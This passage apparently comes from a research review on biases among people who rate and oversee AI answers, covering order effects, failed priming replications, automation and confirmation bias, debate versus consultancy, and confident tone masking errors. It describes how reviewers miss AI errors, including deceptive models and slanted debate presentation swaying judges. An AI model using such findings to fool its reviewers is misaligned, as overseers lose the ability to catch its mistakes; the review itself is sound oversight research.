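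Giving each rater a different random order also makes raters disagree more. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. Each annotator saw the texts in a different order, and the paper suggests that this may explain part of their disagreement. A developer who judges data by how well raters agree could be tempted to give everyone the same order, but agreement would then improve only because the raters shared the same bias.

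Randomising does little for a single run, as Wang and Pananjady point out, because one competition has only one order and some competitor has to go first. They propose correcting the scores afterwards. Their starting point is that a sensible judge who knows nothing about the later candidates should score cautiously at first. If the newest of t candidates ranks r-th from the bottom so far, the best estimate of its final place is

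r / (t + 1)

of the way up the ranking. The first candidate gets 1/2 whatever its quality. Suppose the best of three answers comes first, then the worst, then the middle one. The scores are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, so the best and the middle answer tie.

The correction uses each score to infer where the judge ranked the item among those already seen. The third score, 1/2, places that answer between the other two, which recovers the right ranking. Real raters' scores are noisy, but in simulations and in experiments with online workers, the method often ranked items better than the raw scores did. It corrects for caution at the start of a run but not for overreaction to the previous item, and it produces a ranking rather than a score that a developer could compare with a fixed threshold.

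A fixed limit needs reference examples, which are answers with agreed scores that raters see before they start and again at intervals. These give raters a sense of the range, which people in Hsee's experiments lacked. Wang and Pananjady say that the method works well for essays in the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, where full-time graders score occasional calibration essays and get feedback when their scores stray. They add that it suits large pools of items that change slowly. AI outputs may not meet this condition, since each new model can change the range.

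The examples given to raters can also shift their standards. Scholer's raters changed their standard after 20 documents of similar quality, so a set of excellent examples could make every rater too harsh. The set should cover the whole scale, including the rare, terrible answers that raters might otherwise never see.

A developer can check whether raters' standard has shifted by repeating some items across batches, as Thomas and colleagues recommend. They report that in Scholer's research on duplicates, raters gave a near-identical document a different label 15% to 24% of the time. If repeated answers score 3 points lower on average in the second batch, the developer can add 3 points to that batch before comparing it with the first, provided that the drift affected all kinds of answer equally. The repeats should be far enough apart that raters don't recognise them, because a rater who remembers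 the earlier score may give it again and hide the drift.

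## Priming by incidental cues

The answers that surround an item at least give raters something to compare it with. Some psychologists have claimed that cues with no bearing on the task, such as a flag in a photograph or a faint picture of money, also change people's judgments. If they are right, almost anything on a rater's screen could distort the ratings.

Psychologists use the word "priming" for two effects. Social priming, in which an incidental cue supposedly changes attitudes or behaviour, has one of the worst replication records in psychology. Semantic priming, a much more modest effect in which reading one word speeds up recognition of a related word, is well established.

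### Faster recognition of related words

People recognise the word "doctor" faster after reading "nurse" than after reading "cat". The usual explanation is that the mind links related concepts, so reading "nurse" partly activates "doctor", and the reader needs less input to recognise it.

*Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people recognize a word faster after seeing a related one, using 25,163 participants across 19 languages. Participants saw one string of letters at a time and pressed a key to indicate whether it was a real word. Half of the strings were invented words. Participants responded to a word about 31 milliseconds faster after a related word than after an unrelated one, with a margin of error below one millisecond. Responses were faster on average after related words in every language.

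The effect is small, at about 0.12 standard deviations of a person's response times overall and between 0.09 and 0.15 in each language. Priming scores are also almost useless for telling people apart. Their reliability was only about 0.08 when Buchanan and colleagues measured priming separately in two halves of each participant's trials. This matters little to a developer, because recognising a word 31 milliseconds sooner does not change anyone's verdict on an AI answer.

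### Cues that supposedly change attitudes

Social priming adds a second step, in which the activated concept affects what people think or do. In 1996, Bargh and colleagues reported that people walked more slowly after seeing words related to old age. In 1998, Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg reported that people did 13% better on a trivia test after exposure to the word "professor" than after exposure to "soccer hooligans". The evidence for semantic priming supports only the first step, since a concept can come to mind more easily without changing anyone's behaviour.

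The two Many Labs projects tested several effects of incidental cues and wording, most of them on between 4,900 and 7,900 people.

| Cue | Supposed effect | Original d | Many Labs d |
|---|---|---|---|
| American flags in photographs | More conservative opinions | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Faint banknotes behind a form | More support for the existing social system | 0.80 | −0.02 |
| Copying out a story about sabotaging a colleague | Stronger desire for cleaning products | 1.02 | 0.00 |
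| A hard-to-read font | Better reasoning | 0.63 or 0.64 | −0.03 |
| A longer line between a manager and the team on a chart | The manager seems more powerful | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Calling people "consumers" rather than "individuals" | Less trust in them | 0.87 | 0.12 |

In the flag experiment, people estimated the time of day in four photographs and then answered eight questions about political issues. For half of them, two photographs contained an American flag. Klein and colleagues used the original photographs and counted only the American samples, none of which showed a significant effect in the predicted direction. Their pooled result makes an effect larger than about 0.10 unlikely. In the banknote experiment, one of the 36 samples showed a significant effect in the predicted direction, about as many as chance would produce. Neither experiment showed an effect even among people who did its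 task first, before other tasks in the session could have interfered with the cues.

The moral cleansing result came from a study of 27 people. They copied a first-person story about either helping or sabotaging a colleague, supposedly for research on handwriting, and then rated how desirable various products were. Those who copied the sabotage story rated cleaning products higher, as if they wanted to wash away the guilt. When Klein and colleagues repeated the study with 7,001 people, both groups gave the cleaning products an average of 3.95 out of 7.

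Only the last effect in the table replicated, at about a seventh of its original size. People read about a water shortage and rated how much they trusted others to save water. The average was 3.92 out of 7 when the text called everyone "consumers" and 4.10 when it called them "individuals". Klein and colleagues describe this as priming, but the word was hardly incidental, because it described the people participants had to judge.

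### Hard-to-read text does not make people think harder

The font experiment matters most for AI oversight because it suggests an easy way to make reviewers more careful. Alter and colleagues proposed in 2007 that people who struggle to read a problem take this as a sign that it is difficult and switch to slower, more analytical thinking. They gave 41 people logic puzzles in either a clear font or a small, grey, italic one. On the moderately difficult puzzles, people got 64% right with the poor font and 42% with the clear one. A developer who believed this might make an approval screen slightly hard to read so that reviewers don't approve things without thinking.

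Klein and colleagues found no such benefit. On the original researchers' advice, their closest comparison included only the 2,580 people who took the test in English in a laboratory, since people at home could enlarge the text. Those with the poor font solved an average of 1.10 puzzles, and those with the clear font solved 1.13. Across all 6,935 participants, the poor font slightly lowered scores on the two puzzles that Alter and colleagues had analysed (d = −0.05).

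The failure of the font effect is not evidence against other ways of slowing reviewers down, such as making them record an estimate before they see the AI's answer, because those methods change what reviewers have to do rather than how the text looks. But developers have no reason to expect hard-to-read text to make reviews more careful, and it also makes the screen harder to use.

### Hostile words and an ambiguous man

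Social priming would be a particular concern for people who review violent or abusive material. In 1979, Srull and Wyer had participants rearrange jumbled words into short phrases, many of them hostile, and then read about a man whose behaviour was ambiguous. Participants who had worked with a greater number of hostile phrases rated the man about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. By analogy, a moderator who has just read a series of threats might see a threat in a blunt but harmless AI answer.

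McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, repeated the experiment at 26 laboratories, and only one found a significant effect. The pooled difference was less than a tenth of a point, with a 95% confidence interval (0.004 to 0.16) that barely excluded zero. On a second measure, ratings of ambiguous actions, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

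Critics objected that these participants sat in lecture halls in groups of at least 50, whereas the original participants came to a laboratory in groups of four to eight. They also noted that all the sites had used materials that one researcher had tested at one location, and a phrase that seems hostile in one country may not seem so in another. *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect* (McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues, 2021) reports a new study at 29 laboratories, designed to answer both objections.

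Participants worked in a laboratory, and each site ran two versions of the experiment. One used the standard materials. For the other, each site wrote at least 50 aggressive phrases, 50 harmless phrases and two descriptions of an ambiguous person, and had at least 20 people from its own participant pool rate them. It then built that version from the phrases rated most and least aggressive. In the hostile condition, 24 of the 30 phrases were aggressive, compared with none in the neutral condition.

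The standard version produced a d of 0.09 among 2,123 people (95% interval −0.04 to 0.22), and the locally tested version produced a d of 0.05 among 2,579 people (95% interval −0.04 to 0.15). A small effect therefore remains possible. If the true effect were 0.09, a laboratory would need nearly 4,000 participants for a good chance of detecting it.

Rearranging 30 phrases takes only a few minutes, so the experiment does not show that reading abuse all day is harmless. Long exposure could affect moderators through distress or fatigue, which these studies did not test.

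### Who succeeds in replicating social priming

*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 findings. The replications included 30,372 people, compared with 3,087 in the original studies. Only 12 of the 70 (17%) found a significant effect in the original direction.

The strongest predictor of success was whether the team included an author of the original study. Of the 18 replications with an original author, 12 succeeded, and the average d was 0.40. None of the 52 replications by independent teams succeeded, and their average d was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.03.

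The failure of all 52 replications is what one would expect if the effects did not exist. Chance alone would give each replication a 2.5% probability of a significant result in the predicted direction, so all 52 would fail about a quarter of the time. If each had even a 10% probability of success, all 52 would fail only about once in 250 times.

Flexible analysis and selective publication offer a simpler explanation for the original authors' better results than greater skill at running the experiments. Only one of the 12 successful teams had registered its plans in advance, and larger replications were less likely to succeed than smaller ones, although a real effect should be easier to detect with more participants. Mac Giolla and colleagues doubt the skill explanation because more than 160 researchers worked on the independent replications, so the skill would have to be very rare.

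### The case for social priming

Defenders of social priming, including Cesario, Stroebe and Strack, argue that the effects of subtle cues depend on context. A flag or a phrase may mean different things to different people, so a failed replication may only show that the cue did not suit its new audience. This argument is reasonable in principle, and researchers have tested it in several ways.

The most direct test is the 2021 hostility study, in which locally tested phrases did no better than the standard ones. In Many Labs 1, most sites outside the United States used pictures of their own currency. Carter and colleagues, who ran the original flag study, suggested that the effect might depend on how strongly people identify as American or how conservative they think the typical American is. Klein and colleagues asked about both and found that the answers made almost no difference. The flag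 and banknote results varied between sites no more than expected by chance.

Defenders can always suggest another untested condition. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that the original researchers need to specify when an effect should appear, since otherwise no result could count against it. A developer also cannot use an effect that depends on unknown conditions, because there is no way to tell whether the review screen meets those conditions.

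Another objection is that sceptics may have chosen the weakest findings to replicate. Mac Giolla and colleagues accept that the 35 findings that independent teams tested were not a random sample. They also discuss a 2023 meta-analysis of the wider literature by Dai and colleagues, which concluded that priming effects on behaviour are real. But selective publication biases a meta-analysis, and statistical corrections for that bias are imperfect. The independent replications seem the better guide, though they cannot rule out every priming effect.

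Defenders also argue that repeated-measures designs, in which each person responds after several different cues, are better at detecting priming. These designs are more precise because each person serves as their own comparison. If people's scores under two cues correlated at 0.8, testing 700 people under both would be as precise as splitting 7,000 people into two groups. But several of the Many Labs tests had about 7,000 participants, so low precision cannot explain their results.

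A repeated-measures design, which shows a new cue just before every response, might still produce a stronger effect. The 70 replications do not settle this, because Mac Giolla and colleagues left out studies of this kind, most of which did not report the figures needed to calculate comparable effect sizes. A cue that changes before each decision is also quite different from a logo or background that stays on the screen all day.

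### What "priming" means in studies of raters

In research on raters, "priming" usually refers to an earlier task or instruction that directs attention to a particular kind of error. Gautam and Srinath, for example, warn that instructions may "prime" the people who label data. Someone who has spent an hour checking answers for invented citations will probably keep looking for them in the next task, because the first task taught them what to look for. That influence is not incidental, so it does not contradict the failures described above.

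Instructions can have large effects even when incidental cues have none. In Many Labs 2, whether the instructions used "belongs to" or "most similar to" strongly affected how people sorted objects, while the font and the line on the chart made almost no difference to other judgments.

A developer could compare the effects of explicit instructions and incidental cues in an experiment. Raters would review answers containing equal numbers of invented citations and arithmetic errors. One group would be told to check citations, another would see a picture of a library in the margin, and a third would see neither. The first group should catch more invented citations than the third, and might miss more arithmetic errors. Social priming predicts that the second group would also catch more invented citations, but the replications suggest that it would perform like the third.

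If a rating guide describes factual errors in detail and barely mentions unsafe advice, every rater may penalise factual errors more heavily, and the reward model will learn that imbalance. The guide should cover each kind of error in proportion to its importance. Developers should also keep the preceding tasks the same across any batches they intend to compare.

### Where interface effort would be wasted

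Developers do not need to remove flags, pictures of money or decorative images from a review screen to protect the ratings, though removing clutter can make the screen easier to use. They also should not expect a picture of a judge or a slogan about vigilance in the margin to make reviewers stricter.

Even if such cues had a small effect, a banner shown beside every answer would not change which answer wins a comparison. It could affect whether an answer reaches a fixed pass mark, but an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, about the largest consistent with the flag result, would move the average score by only 2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20.

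The wording of a task deserves more attention than the decoration around it. The "consumers" result suggests that a label for the people affected by an action can shift judgments slightly, so a form should not call them "consumers" in one item and "patients" in the next unless the difference matters. The numbers an interface offers as possible answers and the quality of the preceding items can also influence ratings, but neither effect depends on social priming. The formatting of an AI answer is a separate issue, because raters see it as part of what they are judging.

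## Deference to AI answers and the search for confirming evidence

An AI system's answer is relevant to the judgment a reviewer has to make, unlike a flag in the margin. Reviewers would do worse work if they ignored a system that is usually right, so relying on it is not a bias in itself. Reliance becomes dangerous when they keep trusting the system even where it is wrong.

A reviewer may defer to an AI's answer because of automation bias, which is too much trust in a machine's output, or confirmation bias, which can favour any existing belief, wherever it came from. The two can combine when a reviewer who expects the AI to be right looks for support for its answer, finds some, and becomes more certain.

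*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI programs that check code for security flaws, distinguishes two errors caused by automation bias: following wrong advice, and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Most of the experiments below concern wrong advice. The second error matters more in long monitoring work, where fatigue and the rarity of failures make it more likely.

### When deferring is reasonable

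Suppose an AI system answers two-choice questions and is right with probability p. A reviewer accepts a share a of its right answers and rejects a share r of its wrong ones. The reviewer's final accuracy is

p × a + (1 − p) × r

Copying the AI every time gives an accuracy of p. The reviewer does better than that only if

r > (1 − a) × p / (1 − p)

If the AI is right 75% of the time, a reviewer who rejects 5% of its right answers has to catch more than 15% of its wrong ones to be more accurate than someone who accepts every answer. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer has to catch more than 95% of the wrong ones. As AI systems improve, it becomes very hard for a reviewer to raise overall accuracy.

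Overall accuracy is often the wrong goal for oversight, though. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who rejects 5% of right answers and catches 60% of wrong ones is accurate 93% of the time, slightly below the 95% from accepting every answer. But in every 100 answers, the reviewer lets through only 2 wrong ones instead of 5, while blocking about 5 right ones. A team worried about dangerous actions might prefer that.

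A reviewer adds something only by rejecting wrong answers more often than right ones. Experiments on automation bias therefore need to report separately what people do when the AI is wrong and when it is right. In their study of pathologists, Rosbach and colleagues used a strict measure of deference to wrong AI advice, counting cases in which it overturned a correct first judgment.

### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

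Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the AI model was right most of the time but not always. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants first gave their own answer as a probability, then questioned the model freely and revised their answer.

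Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but copying the model's direct answers would have scored 75%. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model's direct answer was wrong. The overall score implies that they rejected roughly 18% of the model's right answers. By the formula above, they would have needed to catch more than half of its wrong answers to beat copying.

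Even 37.5% overstates how well people checked. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model argued for the right answer, contradicting what it had told the researchers. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge or a forbidden outside source, or yielded nothing useful. In the remaining 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. Those 40 make up about a fifth of all the cases where the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues warn that these methods would not work against a model that is consistently mistaken or skilled at deception.

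Half of the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before they questioned it. This made them move less towards the model's direct answer. Recchia and colleagues measured the move in log-odds, the natural logarithm of a probability divided by its complement. The average rise was 1.07 for participants who read the arguments and 1.60 for those who did not. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 74% with the arguments and 83% without them.

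The people who read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the planned test found no significant benefit. Their stated probabilities were less well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others. The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. Recchia and colleagues explain that confidently deferring to the model looks well calibrated when the model is right 75% of the time. The same confidence would score badly with a less accurate model.

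Telling half of the participants about a £6 bonus made no difference, but the bonus depended on whether an AI could improve its own accuracy by imitating their questioning. The reward was remote and nobody earned it, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of paying people for correct answers.

In an earlier experiment with more encouraging results, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people chatting with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. The advantage may have come from people answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That strategy stops improving on the model's answers once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

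### Research after seeing the answer

A short chat gives people little to check an answer against. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

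The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so research that cost $17.50 a question was no more accurate than copying GPT-4. The list may have failed because its questions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

People were on average more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that finding support for any single claim in the AI's reasoning may have raised people's confidence in its conclusion.

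This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. An ordinary web search may also mislead people on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. To separate the two explanations, some people would have to research the same questions after seeing the opposite answer, or no answer. A group of ten worked without AI and scored 73%, which suggests that seeing the answer did not reduce accuracy much overall. But two of the ten outscored all 106 people in the main study and two others did worse than nearly all of them, so a group this small gives only a rough comparison. People in the main study also moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so their research helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones.

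### Newer models

The models in both studies date from 2023. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people, using questions on general knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. The AI was right 69% of the time, and the majority answer of unaided people was right 50%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Using the human answer when the AI was unsure raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, because the AI was often as confident when wrong as when right.

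Xu and colleagues then showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right and by 5.3 when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. As in the older pattern, people took good advice but did not become reliably better at spotting bad advice.

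A second method divided each question into parts and asked people to answer the parts the AI was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not rise on the three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the parts of those questions concerned what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI was deceiving anyone. This result is discouraging for oversight because deception is what reviewers most need to notice.

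### Clinicians and other professionals

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
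|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after bad advice. The experiment was small and the researchers invented the suggestions, so the size of the drop may differ with hospital software. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a larger simulated study of 223 health professionals, also reports that wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved unaided, while correct advice made accurate decisions far more likely.

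*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine tested either online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, or experts on tasks unlike their own work. The four that did not find the bias all tested experts on realistic tasks. The survey suggests that much of the published effect comes from people with no reason to check carefully. However, this count ignores the studies' size and quality, and the radiologists show that experts doing familiar work can still defer heavily.

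*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes another null result, from a randomised trial in which a chatbot prepared material before a clinical consultation. An attempt to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had the chatbot's help did little better than guessing. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but weaker evidence against automation bias, because similar notes don't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

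The evidence on public officials concerns confirmation bias more than deference to machines. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, lists several experiments in which jurors or professional judges showed confirmation bias when given written cases. None of the experiments described here tested programmers approving an agent's code. Unlike radiologists, programmers can often run the code and see whether it works.

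Recchia and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and teams did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. These results don't show how much of the loss comes from trusting the AI too much and how much from trusting it too little.

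Neither bias appears to have been tested in a classic multi-site replication, so the published effect sizes deserve little confidence. But these studies cover tasks as different as mammograms, law, reading and fact-checking, so it is reasonable to believe that people often follow wrong AI advice.

### Distrust of algorithms

People also reject good advice. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a gap that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so any bias among the doctors with access was not towards accepting whatever the model wrote.

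Algorithm aversion is a preference for human decisions over those of an algorithm. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by Dietvorst and colleagues that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it outperforms humans overall. This effect did not appear in Beck and colleagues' own experiment, where people treated the next seven AI suggestions much the same whether the first three were all right or all wrong. This also counts against the idea that a few early successes make reviewers careless, though three suggestions may be too few to build or destroy trust.

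Participants' prior attitudes toward AI mattered more. About 1,230 of them had answered questions about AI before the task. Those with a more negative view of AI missed fewer of its errors, wrongly rejected more of its correct figures, and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues conclude that developers should measure reviewers' attitudes and select a diverse group.

Hiring sceptical reviewers on this evidence would be a mistake, because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. A reviewer who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57%, and one who accepted every suggestion would have scored 43%. Suspicion improves accuracy when the AI is wrong that often, but it could lower accuracy with a system that is right 95% of the time. Distrust, like automation bias, leads reviewers to treat right and wrong answers too similarly.

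### One adviser or two opponents

Researchers who study debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. In the standard version, the researchers assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, so a judge who always defers will score 50%. In a debate, the judge can't defer to both debaters because they disagree, and each has a reason to point out what the other leaves out. This should protect judges against automation bias. It offers less protection against confirmation bias, since a judge can still side with whichever debater supports what the judge already believed.

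Four experiments tested both methods with human judges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the advisers could quote from a text that the judge could not read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which people held strong views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used scientific and technical developments that few people know about, such as mirror life.

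| Experiment | Advisers | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | 84% | 74% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | AI | 78% | 80% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | AI | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 49% |

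Debate was about ten points ahead in every row but one. The exception was with AI advisers in 2023, probably because those systems argued so badly for wrong answers. Dishonest human consultants, by comparison, fooled the judges 40% of the time. In the 2024 experiment, the most common mistake in consultancy was failing to get key evidence out of a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer and quoting selectively. Most mistakes in debate happened because the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations.

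Rahman and colleagues provide the most detail on judges' beliefs. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and ran 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy lowered it from 61% to 60%. The consultant talked judges with mainstream views out of a correct answer in 23% of sessions, compared with 9% for debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15 points for this group and about 5 for the sceptics, and the sceptics' result could be due to chance.

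Their figures also show how strongly a single adviser can sway people. When the consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% if it was wrong, so judges could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but these rates look more like deference, since a wrong consultant still changed about half of the correct answers it opposed.

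Debate helped judges less when they were confident in a wrong answer. Judges who started with a wrong answer and low confidence corrected it in 62% of debates, compared with 33% for those who started with high confidence. The confident judges corrected their answers slightly more often in consultancy (42%), though chance could explain that difference. The lower correction rate among confident judges in debate is what confirmation bias would produce, and it supports Irving and Askell's worry that debate amplifies what a judge brings to it.

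Carro and colleagues ran the most recent test, in which each participant judged a single debate or consultancy. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate and fell from 51% to 49% with consultancy. The debate group started below chance, so some of its rise may only be a return towards 50%. The groups had roughly 90 and 80 people, so the final gap of 9 points has a margin of error of about 15 points. The experiment fits the earlier results but doesn't establish on its own that debate beats consultancy.

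Carro and colleagues also compared ways of combining several judges. When they pooled the judges' independent verdicts after a debate and weighted them by confidence, the pooled verdict was right 65% of the time. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. Developers with several judges should collect their votes separately.

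Debate warrants caution for two reasons. First, its advantage depends on the judge lacking evidence that the debaters can supply. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that the gains over consultancy have been smaller in mathematics, coding and logic. Second, debaters can influence judges by means other than evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that slanting one side's presentation moved human verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

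The comparison also favors debate, because the consultant is assigned its side and is wrong half the time. A real AI assistant chooses its own answer and is usually right, so deferring to it works far better. Recchia and colleagues used this more realistic setup, called open consultancy, in both of their studies. In 2025 they knew of no published test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. The experiments of Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues don't compare a method with open consultancy, because both assigned the consultant's side.

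### What EU law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. It requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which it calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system.

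These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that this regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. Article 14 concerns systems in use, so it does not cover people who rate answers to train a chatbot.

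Knowing that an AI can be wrong is a weak safeguard against deferring to it. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies knew that the AI was sometimes wrong, yet they did no better than if they had copied its answers. A provider could meet the awareness requirement with a warning or a training course without showing that overseers catch more errors. A more informative test would give overseers a sample of outputs with known answers and report how often they accept the right ones and the wrong ones.

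### Which remedies help

Psychologists have long advised people to consider the opposite by asking what would be true if their first view were wrong. Lord and colleagues reported in 1984 that this reduces confirmation bias, and Recchia and colleagues based their two-sided arguments on the idea. Reading an opposing argument takes less effort than inventing one, so the experiment by Recchia and colleagues only partly tests the original advice.

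Asking people to reflect can also make their judgments worse if the question is badly chosen. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared prompts that made people think about an AI's plan before accepting it. People who answered "what if" questions judged the plans most accurately. Those who considered the plan's assumptions were the least accurate, worse than people who had no prompt. Few of the differences in over-reliance were statistically significant, so a developer should test a prompt before making every reviewer answer it.

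Two-sided arguments are worthwhile when a missed error is much more harmful than a false alarm. For example, a reviewer deciding whether an agent may delete a database could read the best case for and against it. For routine questions on which the AI is nearly always right, the second argument takes time to read and makes a bad answer look more credible than it is. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when weak AI models were the judges, hearing the other side helped if the overseen model was wrong and hurt if it was right. Recchia and colleagues did not see the same loss with people, but theirs is a single study with an old model.

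Explanations don't reliably reduce over-reliance on AI answers. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which they increased it, and other research in which they reduced it when checking the AI's output was much easier than solving the task from scratch. A link to the exact log line that proves a claim makes checking that easy, but a fluent paragraph of reasoning usually doesn't.

Delaying the AI's advice until reviewers have recorded their own judgment preserves an independent answer, as the evidence on anchoring showed, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' studies recorded a probability first and still moved towards wrong answers.

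Paying for accuracy has a poor record so far. Besides the remote £6 bonus, Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of their workers, with no meaningful effect. The second wave of Recchia and colleagues' study offered the strongest incentive, $15 for each correct answer. Among people without the list of research questions, accuracy was 74% in both waves. This comparison is rough because the researchers changed other instructions between the waves and did not assign people to them at random. A bonus can only increase effort, and these reviewers mostly lacked a good way to check. The money would probably help more if spent on tests, source documents or an expert's time.

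## Confident style, length and source labels

When reviewers have no good way to check an answer, a confident tone, a tidy list, a long explanation or a respected author can each make it look right. These cues are often informative, because people who know a subject tend to write about it with more confidence and detail. They mislead reviewers when an AI system can produce them without knowing the subject.

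Many raters respond to these cues the same way, and most of the cues are features of the answer itself, so training can amplify them, as it did the preference for length in the earlier worked example.

### Confident answers and overlooked errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) ran an early experiment on tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had language models summarise news, describe products and explain how to do things. In hidden instructions, they told the models to sound either cautious and uncertain, as if they did not know the topic, or authoritative and persuasive. They also varied the complexity, with one instruction for words suited to a child and another for an expert's technical terms. Some online workers rated the overall quality of the answers, and others marked specific errors. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error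 rates.

Workers reported too few factual errors in every tone, but the shortfall was much larger for confident answers.

| Tone of the answers | Workers' factual error rate compared with the researchers' |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 5.3 points too low |
| No instruction | 16.2 points too low |
| Assertive | 22.3 points too low |

Workers also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Complex language did not have the same effect. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased, but the differences in the table are large.

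Factual errors also had little influence on the overall quality ratings, which depended far more on whether the model had refused to answer. In a separate test, workers marked answers as less factual when they came from a different prompt, even though the prompt doesn't affect whether a claim is true. The researchers suspect a halo effect, in which workers formed an overall impression first and it influenced their other judgments.

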